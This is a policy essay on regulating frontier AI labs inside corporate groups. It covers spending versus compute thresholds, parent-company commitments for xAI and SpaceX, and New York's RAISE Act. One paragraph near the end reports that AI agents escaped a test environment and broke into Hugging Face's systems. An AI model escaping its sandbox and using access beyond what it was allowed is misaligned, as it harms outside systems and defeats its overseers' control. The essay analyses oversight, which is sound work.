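Any rule on affiliates needs a test to decide which labs it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the test should be based on the company rather than the model. Its example test would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

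One argument against model-based tests is that training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics because it spent longer reasoning about each question, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the operations used to generate training data, or those in a failed run that the developer restarted.

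Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any particular model. Someone may steal a valuable algorithm, an insider may sabotage security systems, or a developer may quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. A parent company could abolish that body at its lab without changing any of the lab's models.

Company-based duties would also avoid one problem with affiliates. Under the state laws, xAI's duty to publish a report can depend on whether giving Tesla a model counts as deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they discover in models they are training, storing or deploying. A model at Tesla would then belong in the report if xAI was still developing it, whether or not the transfer counted as deployment.

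The best argument for a compute test is that it is easier to check. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is relatively straightforward to measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this once worked so well because regulators could follow the scarce chips and energy that larger training runs needed, and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a third approach, in which Congress would have a federal AI centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that capabilities are uncertain and disputed, and that a developer might avoid looking for them if finding one brought it under the law.

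The compute test has a further advantage for labs inside corporate groups, because a group can change what its lab spends but not how many operations a training run takes. For example, if a parent supplies compute worth $900 million without charging for it, a lab with $250 million a year in staff and other costs spends only that $250 million.

| Spending test | Lab's own spending | With the parent's compute |
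|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in one year | $250 million: not covered | $1.15 billion: covered |
| More than $1 billion over three years | $750 million: not covered | $3.45 billion: covered |

The second test comes from RAISE Act 2.0, a New York bill that two legislators introduced in late October 2026. It would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies that have no public product yet. To cover such companies inside corporate groups, the state would have to count compute from affiliates at its market value, whether or not anyone paid for it.

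Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. They answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, including piercing the corporate veil and the common-control tests used in banking. The common-control tests are much more promising, because courts pierce the veil only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to know in advance whom its rules cover. They argue more convincingly that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

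They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small for their test. They accept that company-based rules would then be insufficient, and say they have no very good answer for the developers left out. They also allow for a law that covers any developer meeting either a spending test or a compute test. This is the better choice for labs in corporate groups, because a low internal price would not exempt a lab from the compute test, and an efficient training method would not exempt it from the spending test.

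Neither test settles whether the parent has duties of its own. The same gap could appear if the industry regulated itself, an idea under consideration in the US government. An article in Lawfare describes a body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals going to a supervising agency and then to federal court. If xAI were a member and SpaceX were not, the body could punish xAI for releasing a model on SpaceX's orders.

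### Five options

An overseer could seek any of the five commitments below by agreement, and a legislature could require them. The last column matters because xAI's ultimate owner changed in February 2026 and could change again.

| Option | What it would cost | Effect of a reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| The parent signs the lab's safety framework | Little money, but more exposure to lawsuits | A new parent is not bound, so it should have to sign before it takes over |
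| The parent guarantees the lab's liabilities | A possible payout and dearer borrowing | The guarantee should continue for models released before a sale |
| The lab gives advance notice of major transfers | Delay, legal work and some risk of leaks | The reorganisation should itself require notice |
| One named executive is responsible for safety | A senior salary, and giving that person power to refuse a release | The appointment needs renewing if the executive's superiors change |
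| Affiliates open their records | Staff time and protection for secrets | A company that leaves the group should keep its old records available |

SpaceX's signature would address authority, one of the four questions used earlier to test a safety commitment. It would be most useful if SpaceX also promised not to overrule xAI's safety staff without giving a written reason. A signature from X.AI Holdings in 2025 would not have bound SpaceX a year later.

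A parent can largely control how much a guarantee costs it. The lab in the earlier example has $200 million in assets and a 30% chance of owing $1 billion if it skips its tests. A parent that guaranteed the other $800 million would lose $240 million on average if the lab skipped the tests, but only $8 million if the lab ran them and they reduced the chance of harm to 1%.

The wording of a guarantee matters as much as its size. US bank regulators have long expected a parent to be a "source of strength" for its banks. In 1988 the Federal Reserve ordered the Texas group MCorp to support its failing banks, and MCorp resisted. Regulators closed 20 of its 25 banks the following year, while the dispute was still in court. Congress wrote the duty into statute only in 2010. A lab's overseer should therefore get the parent to sign a guarantee that states an amount and a payment date while the parent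 is still solvent and willing.

Advance notice should cover a short list of events: giving an affiliate a copy of model weights, transferring control of the lab's chips, pledging them to a lender, and cutting the protected safety budget. A 30-day wait would be reasonable for most of these but dangerous in an emergency, when the lab may have to move weights or shut down servers within minutes. In that case, notice should follow the event.

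British banking has a precedent for holding a named executive responsible for an affiliate's work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a technology company owned by its Spanish parent, Sabadell. The system failed and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the affiliate was ready. A safety chief at xAI could face a similar problem with data centres that SpaceX runs. But such a penalty is fair only if the executive can refuse to proceed. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement. At xAI, that officer would have to report to SpaceX's board, since xAI has no independent board.

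Access to records would make the other four rules easier to enforce. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers had only a few days and limited company information to review the incident. If the chips or logs belong to an affiliate, researchers may be unable to begin such a review.

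SpaceX could give xAI a signature and open its records within weeks, at little expense, so an overseer should ask for those first. A guarantee will be harder to get without a law, because SpaceX would give up the main financial benefit of keeping xAI in a separate company.

### What New York has announced

Some of these options are most likely to become rules in New York. The state's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already receives insurers' notices of deals with affiliates. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expects the department to bring a "supervisory mindset" much closer to a banking regulator's. He predicts that it will strictly enforce filing and fee requirements, but is less sure about vaguer standards, such as which safety incidents a developer must report.

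The department's new AI office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee, announced in September, is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). As deputy director, he will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The attorney general has set up a separate unit to bring cases under the Act. The state also plans a centre for independent testing of frontier models (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*).

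These announcements concern staff, registration and testing, and do not include rules on dealings between affiliates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department can make rules "as needed", a broad power that California's law does not give its own agency. The department must first publish a proposal and take comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The comment period would be the natural time for outsiders to ask for rules on affiliates.

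DIGIT could do a lot with the disclosure statement that already has to list a developer's owners, because it decides what else the statement contains. It could ask which affiliates supply the lab's compute, which hold its weights, who can overrule its safety staff, and whether the parent has signed the framework. Because of the duty to refile, DIGIT would also learn of any change to these answers, though only afterwards.

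Enforcement of the filing requirement is weak. A developer that fails to file the statement, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so customers and journalists could at least see who is missing.

DIGIT probably can't use its rules to make a parent sign a framework or guarantee a lab's debts, because the Act puts its duties on the developer. Under RAISE Act 2.0, independent examiners licensed by the state would assess developers' safety practices, and DIGIT could limit the compute a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Legislators should make sure such a limit also covers affiliates. Otherwise SpaceX could get around an order against xAI by running the same training job through another subsidiary.
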